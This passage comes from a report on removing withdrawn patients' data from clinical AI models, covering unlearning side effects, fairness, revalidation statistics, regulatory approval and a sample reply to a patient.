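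The group's plan to retrain every two months avoids both the chain of edits and the need to keep the notes. A hospital that pretrained its own model and can afford to retrain it only once a year might make 11 monthly edits between retrainings. After the last edit, the model would have 72% of its original utility if each edit lost 3%, or 99% if each lost 0.1%. The hospital needs to measure its own loss over a full year of edits before relying on this schedule.

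### Missed cancers behind a stable average

An edit can also change which mistakes a model makes. Falcao and Cordeiro, in *Does Machine Unlearning Preserve Clinical Safety?*, trained an image model to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones and removed 20% of the training images in one round. On the 2,005 test images, of which 392 showed malignant lesions, the results were:

| Method | Malignant lesions found | Benign lesions correctly cleared | Average of the two |
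|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 77% | 83% | 80% |
| Further training on the remaining images | 71% | 87% | 79% |
| Random labels | 68% | 90% | 79% |
| SalUn | 72% | 88% | 80% |
| SalUn, adjusted for clinical risk | 78% | 85% | 81% |

The averages are nearly identical, but the random-label method missed about 125 cancers, while retraining missed about 90. The random-label method makes the model forget an image by training it on a wrong label, and with only two labels, the wrong label for a cancer is always "benign". SalUn also trains on wrong labels but changes only selected weights. Falcao and Cordeiro's adjusted version trains the model to be uncertain about the malignant images it has to forget, rather than to classify them as benign.

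How bad this looks depends on how heavily missed cancers are weighted against false alarms. If the two count equally, the random-label model is better than the retrained one because it raised about 110 fewer false alarms. If a missed cancer counts as 20 false alarms, the researchers' illustrative figure, the random-label model's weighted error total is about 30% higher.

The differences were smaller after half the images were removed. The three standard methods then found 74% to 75% of malignant lesions, and retraining found 76%. On slides of bowel tissue, the methods stayed within two percentage points of retraining. The skin result may therefore be partly chance, but the mechanism would also apply to a language model that assigns diagnosis codes. Training the group's model to answer "no" to lead poisoning on the organist's note would teach it to miss the next case.

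In the study, the retrained skin model's AUC was 0.90 without a fifth of the images and 0.87 without half of them, so even a large random loss had a limited effect on overall performance.

### Which patients get worse predictions

*Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records* examined whether deletions harmed some ethnic groups more than others. For each model, the researchers calculated the share of true cases it detected in each group, then took the standard deviation of those shares. A value of 7 points means a typical group's detection rate was about 7 percentage points from the average. The figures below are for models that had lost 10% of their training patients. The researchers trained the COVID-19 models on Oxford patients and tested them elsewhere.

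| Test | Original | Retrained | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, many US hospitals | 7.0 | 7.4 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| Death, many US hospitals | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| Death, Boston | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| COVID-19, Portsmouth | 8.7 | 11.2 | 14.8 | 13.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19, Bedfordshire | 14.8 | 12.9 | 15.2 | 15.4 | 10.2 |

Gradient ascent and SCRUB widened the fairness gaps in all five tests. Retraining left them about the same in intensive care, widened them in Portsmouth and narrowed them in Bedfordshire, so losing data can make a model more or less fair. Some of these results are based on very few people. Portsmouth's 13,592 patients included 72 Black patients, and if they caught COVID-19 at the same rate as everyone else there, about eight were true cases. One more missed case would lower that group's detection rate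 by 12 or 13 percentage points.

The study's method, fair unlearning, adds a penalty for giving different predictions to patients from different groups who have the same outcome. Before each step, the software removes any part of the forgetting gradient that would reduce accuracy or increase the penalty. The resulting models were fairer than the retrained ones, but the comparison is a little misleading because a hospital could use the same penalty when it retrains. It would then get the fairness benefit without the drop in accuracy that fair unlearning still caused.

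### When the people who withdraw have something in common

The clinical tests above removed patients or images at random or in proportion to each diagnosis, but real withdrawals may follow a different pattern. No study seems to have examined who withdraws from the training of a clinical model, and the nearest evidence is about who consents in the first place. In a 2009 review in the *BMJ*, Kho and colleagues compared people who did and did not let researchers use their medical records, and found differences in age, sex, race, education, income and health. The direction of these differences varied from study to study, so a hospital can't predict which groups it will lose. UK Biobank's experience suggests that bad news also affects withdrawals, and such news often concerns one clinic or one disease.

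Suppose a newspaper reports a data leak at the occupational health clinic that treats most of the hospital group's 40 lead poisoning patients. Many of these patients know each other through a support group, and 28 withdraw consent. They make up under 5% of the 600 withdrawals the hospital group expects in five years, and 0.014% of its patients. If the 600 were a random sample of all patients, they would include an average of 0.12 lead poisoning patients, and usually none.

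The model now has 12 patients to learn from. If one lead poisoning patient in ten has seizures, the chance that the training data include at least one such case is 98.5% with 40 patients (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) but 72% with 12. If there is no such case, the retrained model has no example in the group's notes that connects seizures with lead, whichever unlearning method is used.

The problem would barely show in the overall results. If the share of lead poisoning cases the model recognises fell from 80% to 50%, its accuracy across all patients would drop by only 0.006 percentage points. Groups in real datasets can be just as small. Among the 855 COVID-19 patients in the Oxford training data, 29 were Black and 13 were of mixed ethnicity.

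The group cannot refuse the 28 withdrawals, and generating synthetic notes from the withdrawn notes would put the patients' data back. Before every training run, the group can count how many patients remain for each important diagnosis. Where the number is too low, it could ask new patients with the condition for consent, let the model retrieve a clinical guideline, or tell clinicians not to rely on the model for that diagnosis.

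### The theory of deletion capacity

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues asked in *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021) how many records a developer can remove before a model becomes noticeably worse. Their "deletion capacity" is the largest number m for which

expected value of [ max over removed sets U with at most m records of F(model after removing U) ] − F* ≤ 0.01

where F is the model's average error on new cases and F* is the lowest average error any model of that type could reach. The removal must also meet the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning. The maximum means that the limit holds even if the worst possible combination of people withdraws.

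"Remember What You Want to Forget" presents a method for removing records from models whose training error is convex. With n training records and d weights, the method can remove on the order of n/d^(1/4) records, while differential privacy alone guarantees only about n/d^(1/2). For a logistic regression with 768 weights trained on 200,000 patients, ignoring constant factors, that is about 38,000 removals compared with 7,200.

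The first formula requires the training error to be convex. A language model's is not, and neither is an adapter's, because an adapter multiplies two trained matrices together. So the formula's result of about 670 for 8 billion weights does not show that the method could handle the 600 withdrawals that the hospital group expects. The method also needs a table of curvatures with d² entries, which is 64 billion billion numbers for 8 billion weights.

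Even where the theory applies, it limits only the average error. If each patient's error lies between 0 and 1, and 40 in 200,000 patients have lead poisoning, a model that went from perfect to completely wrong on all of them would raise the average error by 0.0002, which is one-fiftieth of the increase the definition allows.

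## Revalidating and releasing a model after deletions

Every model that the hypothetical hospital group retrains is a new version of a clinical tool, even if the only change is the removal of 20 patients' data. The group has to test each version before release and decide in advance what to do if the version fails. Porter and colleagues recommend repeating a core set of checks after each deletion, with minimum scores and a limit on how far any score may fall. They don't give numbers for these thresholds, so each hospital has to set its own.

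### Which checks to repeat

Suppose the group uses its model to draft discharge summaries and to estimate from the notes how likely each patient is to have heart failure. A nurse can then follow up every patient whose estimate is above a cut-off.

The group should check the calibration of the heart failure estimates (whether the estimated risks match actual rates) separately from their discrimination, which the AUC measures. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so if a new version doubled every patient's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same but the nurse's list would grow much longer.

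The group should also count missed cases and false alarms separately, because an edit can raise one and lower the other while barely changing the average, as happened with the skin lesions. It should keep the nurse's cut-off fixed during the test and treat any new cut-off as a separate change.

The same counts then need repeating for each subgroup, such as older patients, ethnic minorities and each hospital. If a version that is truly no worse has an 80% chance of passing in each subgroup, its chance of passing in all of ten independent subgroups is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). A poor subgroup result should therefore prompt clinicians to review the cases, and only a large fall should block the release automatically.

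Summaries have no single right answer, so a clinician has to check each one against the chart. The clinician counts false statements, such as a mention of a drug the patient never took, and omissions that could change treatment. Software that compares wording with an older summary can miss both, since "no penicillin allergy" and "penicillin allergy" differ by one word.

### Setting a non-inferiority margin

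A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of performance that the group will accept, and the group has to set it before anyone sees the results. Clinicians can start by estimating the harm a given loss would cause. If the hospitals see 1,000 patients with heart failure each year and the model finds 90% of them, a fall to 88% means 20 more missed cases a year.

They should also compare the margin with the model's benefit. Suppose nurses would find 80% of cases without the model and 90% with it. A 2-point margin then allows a loss of at most a fifth of the benefit. If nurses would find 88% without the model, the same margin allows the loss of the whole benefit.

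The new version passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity (the share of true cases found) lies above −2 percentage points. As with the tests of removal, a finding of "no significant difference" is not enough.

Suppose both versions process the same 980 charts of patients with heart failure. The old version detects 25 cases that the new one misses, the new one detects 23 that the old one misses, and their results match on the rest. Sensitivity changes by −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −1.6 to +1.2, so the new version passes. If those counts were 32 and 16, the change would be −1.6 points and the interval would reach −3.0. The new version would fail because the interval extends past the margin, even though the measured loss is smaller than the margin.

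### How many cases the test needs

The test should rarely pass a version that is truly 2 points worse, and should usually pass one that is no worse. Common choices are a 2.5% chance of passing the worse version (a one-sided 2.5% level) and an 80% chance of passing one that performs equally well (80% power). These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 in the formulas below.

If the group tests the old version on one set of patients and the new version on another, each set needs

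n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / m² = 7.84 × 0.18 / 0.0004 = 3,528 positive cases

where p is the sensitivity, 0.9, and m is the margin, 0.02. Only patients who have the condition count, since sensitivity concerns nobody else.

Testing both versions on the same patients needs far fewer, because cases on which they agree add no noise to the comparison. If they disagree on a share q of the cases,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / m² = 7.84 × 0.05 / 0.0004 = 980 positive cases

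for q = 5%. The number doubles if the versions disagree on 10%. The group can estimate q before the first deletion by training two versions on identical data with different random seeds.

Power of 80% is too low for a test the group repeats six times a year, because one in five good versions would fail. The table assumes 5% disagreement and treats the rounds as independent, but real rounds share test cases, so their failures would cluster somewhat.

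| Power | Positive cases needed | Chance that six equally good versions all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 980 | 26% |
| 90% | About 1,310 | 53% |
| 95% | About 1,620 | 74% |
| 99% | About 2,300 | 94% |

The group might settle on a test set of 1,700 heart failure charts, all from patients outside the training data. Some of those patients will also withdraw consent. If a withdrawal covers testing, the group should delete that patient's charts from the test set and recalculate the old version's score without them. At the expected rate, that would remove about five charts in five years.

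Summaries take longer to test because people have to read them. Suppose the versions disagree on 6% of charts about whether the summary contains a serious error. A 2-point margin would need 1,176 charts, which at ten minutes each is nearly 200 hours of clinicians' time per version. A 5-point margin would need about 190 charts and 32 hours. Most hospitals could manage only the 5-point margin, and they should acknowledge that it would miss a moderate decline.

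### Rare conditions

The formulas assume that the group can find enough patients with the condition. The table, which uses invented rates and 80% power, shows how many patients the group would have to search through to find them.

| Condition | Patients searched, both versions on the same cases | Patients searched, separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, 1 in 20 | 19,600 | 141,000 |
| A condition affecting 1 in 1,000 | 980,000 | 7.1 million |
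| Lead poisoning, 1 in 5,000 | 4.9 million | 35 million |

The group has 40 patients with lead poisoning. If it tested the new version on all 40, it would have none left for training, and even if the new version missed no cases that the old one had found, the true rate of new misses could still be almost 9%. With 20 patients for testing and 20 for training, that upper limit rises to 17%.

No hospital of this size can show that a deletion left its model equally good at recognising lead poisoning. Clinicians can instead read every case on which the model's versions from before and after the deletion disagree, and look for a pattern. The group could also pool results over several rounds or with other hospitals. Until the group has enough cases, the release note should warn clinicians not to treat the model's failure to flag lead poisoning as evidence against the diagnosis.

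### Why the baseline must stay fixed

Suppose a hospital releases a model every month and allows each version's sensitivity to be up to 1 point below the previous version's. If every version lost 1 point, all twelve would pass, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 78% in a year. Requiring the confidence interval for the loss to stay within a set margin slows this decline but does not stop it. With 980 shared cases and a 2-point margin, a version half a point worse than the last would still pass a little over half the time.

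Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. They simulated a developer whose updates alternately lowered sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared). Each update lost 2.5 points on one measure, within the allowed margin of 5, and gained 1.25 on the other. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start. Rules that compared each update with every earlier approved version prevented this decline.

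Comparing new versions only with the first also has a weakness. In another simulation, models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. By then the first version was so easy to beat that using this rule was almost the same as approving everything, and it performed worst of the rules tested. The group should therefore compare each new version with both the first version and the best so far.

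The group can't adopt the rules that Feng and colleagues tested unchanged, because they also require every update to be better on at least one measure, which suits a company selling an improvement. A version released to remove 20 patients' data will usually improve nothing, and the group needs only to show that it is no worse. The group should keep the shared limit that the better rules place on mistaken approvals across many rounds. Without it, if 30 versions are each exactly 2 points worse and each is tested independently at the 2.5% level, the chance of passing at least one is about 53%.

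The group can keep a fixed baseline by saving the first version's answers to the test cases and deleting its weights. Keeping the weights would seem to conflict with the promise to patients, because they contain the data of everyone who has withdrawn since. For heart failure, the saved answers are a list of risks. For summaries, the group should keep only the clinicians' ratings, because the text might repeat something from a withdrawn patient's notes.

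Saved answers cover only the old test cases, and changes in medicine will call for new ones. When the group adds new cases, it should run the current version on them before deleting that version. It also needs an absolute minimum, such as 88% sensitivity, which it can check without an old version.

### When an update fails

If a new version fails, the group cannot keep using the previous one past the promised three months, because it still contains the church organist's data.

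The best protection is a second clean version. The group could train two candidates for each round from the same data with different random seeds, and test the second only if the first fails. On the earlier rough estimate, this adds $8,000 a round, or $48,000 a year. Allowing a second test also raises the chance of passing a bad version, so the group should use a stricter significance level for each test. A second candidate won't help if the missing data causes both to fail.

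The group could also release the new version for restricted use. If it passes the tests for summaries but fails those for heart failure, staff can use it for summaries while the nurse goes back to the method used before the model.

For summaries, the group can always fall back on the published base model with retrieval, because withdrawals from training do not affect that system. Its drafts may be worse, and the group should test it every year so that it is ready. It is a poor fallback for the heart failure estimates, which probably need fine-tuning, as NYU's predictions did.

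If none of these is safe enough, the group has to either retire the model or keep the old version running past the deadline. It should retire a tool that mainly saves time. If switching a tool off suddenly would endanger patients, a short extension with strict access limits and output filters may be defensible, but the group must tell the people who withdrew and give them a new date.

### Which tools fall outside device rules

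The group is responsible for resolving a failed test, but if the model is a medical device, a regulator may also be involved in decisions about the update.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software for billing and scheduling, software that stores or displays records, and some tools that advise clinicians who can check the basis of the advice themselves. A model that suggests billing codes is therefore not a device, and a chart search with citations, like Duke's Scout, probably is not one either. A heart failure score is more likely to be a device if the nurse using it cannot see the reasons behind it.

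The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment, but not software for billing, scheduling or plain storage. Software that writes discharge summaries is a borderline case, because condensing text may also determine which findings a doctor sees. Article 5(5) exempts hospitals from many of the rules when they make a device for their own use, but the device must still meet the general safety requirements, and the hospital must justify why no equivalent product on the market would be suitable.

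Patients can come to the same harm from a tool outside these rules, so the group should run the same checks on both jobs.

### When a deletion round needs approval

In the United States, a device maker generally needs a new submission to the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker can instead have the FDA review a predetermined change control plan in advance. It then need not submit a new application for each change the plan covers, as *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

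A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists. For deletions, they might contain:

- the planned changes: retraining from the same base model with the same script, minus patients who withdrew, up to 1% of the training data
- the methods: the test cases, margins, fixed baseline and fallback described above
- the impact assessment: which diagnoses could lose too many patients, and which other tools use the model's output

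The community of 3,000 patients would exceed that 1% limit, so the maker would need to plan for it separately or submit a new application.

In the EU, most devices that inform diagnosis or treatment need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to check products. The maker must get the notified body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. It is up to the maker to judge whether removing 20 patients' data could do so, and to document that judgement. It would be sensible to agree a standard procedure with the notified body beforehand.

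The AI Act will also require a new conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the law) when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a provider recalibrating a hospital's surgical risk model under a plan declared in advance, and thinks this is probably not a substantial modification. The same should apply to a deletion round that follows such a plan, though the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the term in June 2026.

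Schnurr also warns that the update could disrupt other software. In the example, a ward alarm sets its thresholds from the risk model's scores, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed the alarm. The hospital group should test any tool that uses its model's scores, even when the model itself passes.

These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage, they start on 2 December 2027. A device counts as high-risk under the regulated-product rule only if it requires an outside conformity assessment, so a tool that a hospital makes for itself under Article 5(5) may not qualify.

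Systems in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Retraining on data from slightly fewer patients arguably doesn't change the design, but moving to a new base model probably does. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This deadline may affect public hospitals.

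The rules for devices could change before they apply. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the device regulations that would lift the AI Act's high-risk requirements from devices unless a later Commission act restored them, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains. The Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies and so has a commercial interest, warned that the exemptions could create new risks for patients. The reform is not yet law, so a hospital planning for 2028 should assume that both sets of rules will apply.

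### A year of releases

The organist's letter arrived on 4 May, and the group deleted the old adapters on 3 August, one day before her three-month limit. For someone who wrote on 30 April, just after the previous freeze, the deletion would have come four days late. From the next year, the group therefore keeps old versions for only one week after a release, in case a serious fault appears right away.

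| Freeze the data | Release | Delete old versions | Other work in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December | 20 January | 27 January | Safety committee reviews the margins and the past year's failures |
| 27 February | 20 March | 27 March | Clinicians check new test cases and retire the oldest |
| 29 April | 20 May | 27 May | Staff test the fallback and rehearse switching to it |
| 29 June | 20 July | 27 July | Analysts pool the year's results for rare conditions and small subgroups |
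| 30 August | 20 September | 27 September | Staff follow a fictitious patient's withdrawal from letter to reply |
| 30 October | 20 November | 27 November | Data protection officer checks for new rules and updates the consent form |

Each round has three weeks for training and testing. Retraining takes about 11 days on eight processors, and the schedule has little more than a week to spare before the earliest patient's deadline. If a candidate failed in the third week, there would be no time to train another, so the group has to train two candidates at the start.

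### The release note and the reply

A release note for the July version might read as follows, with invented results:

> Version 7 of the notes model is in use from 20 July. We retrained it without the notes of 20 patients who withdrew consent, and kept the same tasks and heart failure cut-off. On the same 1,700 charts, version 1 found 90.1% of heart failure cases and version 7 found 89.9%. The results rule out a fall of 2 percentage points or more. False alarms and calibration stayed within their limits. Clinicians found a serious error in 7 of 190 summaries from version 7, compared with 8 of 190 from version 1. Clinicians should check every summary against the chart before signing it. We have too few patients to test the model on lead poisoning and the other rare conditions on the attached list, so clinicians should not rule one out because the model does not mention it. Anyone who notices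 a fault should report it to the clinical AI safety lead, who can switch the model off.

The note leaves out how many patients with lead poisoning remain in the training data. If one note gave 40 and the next gave 39, staff could work out that someone with lead poisoning had withdrawn.

The organist should have had a first letter by 4 June, confirming her request and explaining why the model would take longer. The final reply could be:

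> You wrote to us on 4 May to withdraw your notes from the training of our computer model. We found and deleted 14 of your notes in our training data, and 35 questions and answers that our developers had made from them. On 20 July we replaced the model with one trained without them, and on 3 August we deleted the older versions and their backups. Until 20 July, our staff used a model that had learned from your notes, and we cannot undo that. In our tests, it could repeat a distinctive phrase from them. The new model did not do so in 100 attempts, which is a good sign, but no test can rule out every trace. We still have your medical record because we need it to treat you. We also keep a code and a date on a list so that we do not use your notes for training again. The new model may still get some things right about you because it learned them from other patients. It is built on a model that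 another organisation trained, and we cannot remove anything that model had already learned. Another patient's notes, such as a relative's, may also mention you. We remove such lines from the training data when we find them, but we may have missed some. You told us that staff may still use the model in your care, and you can change your mind at any time. If you think it still reveals something from your notes, you can tell us what to ask it and we will test it again. You can also complain to the data protection regulator.
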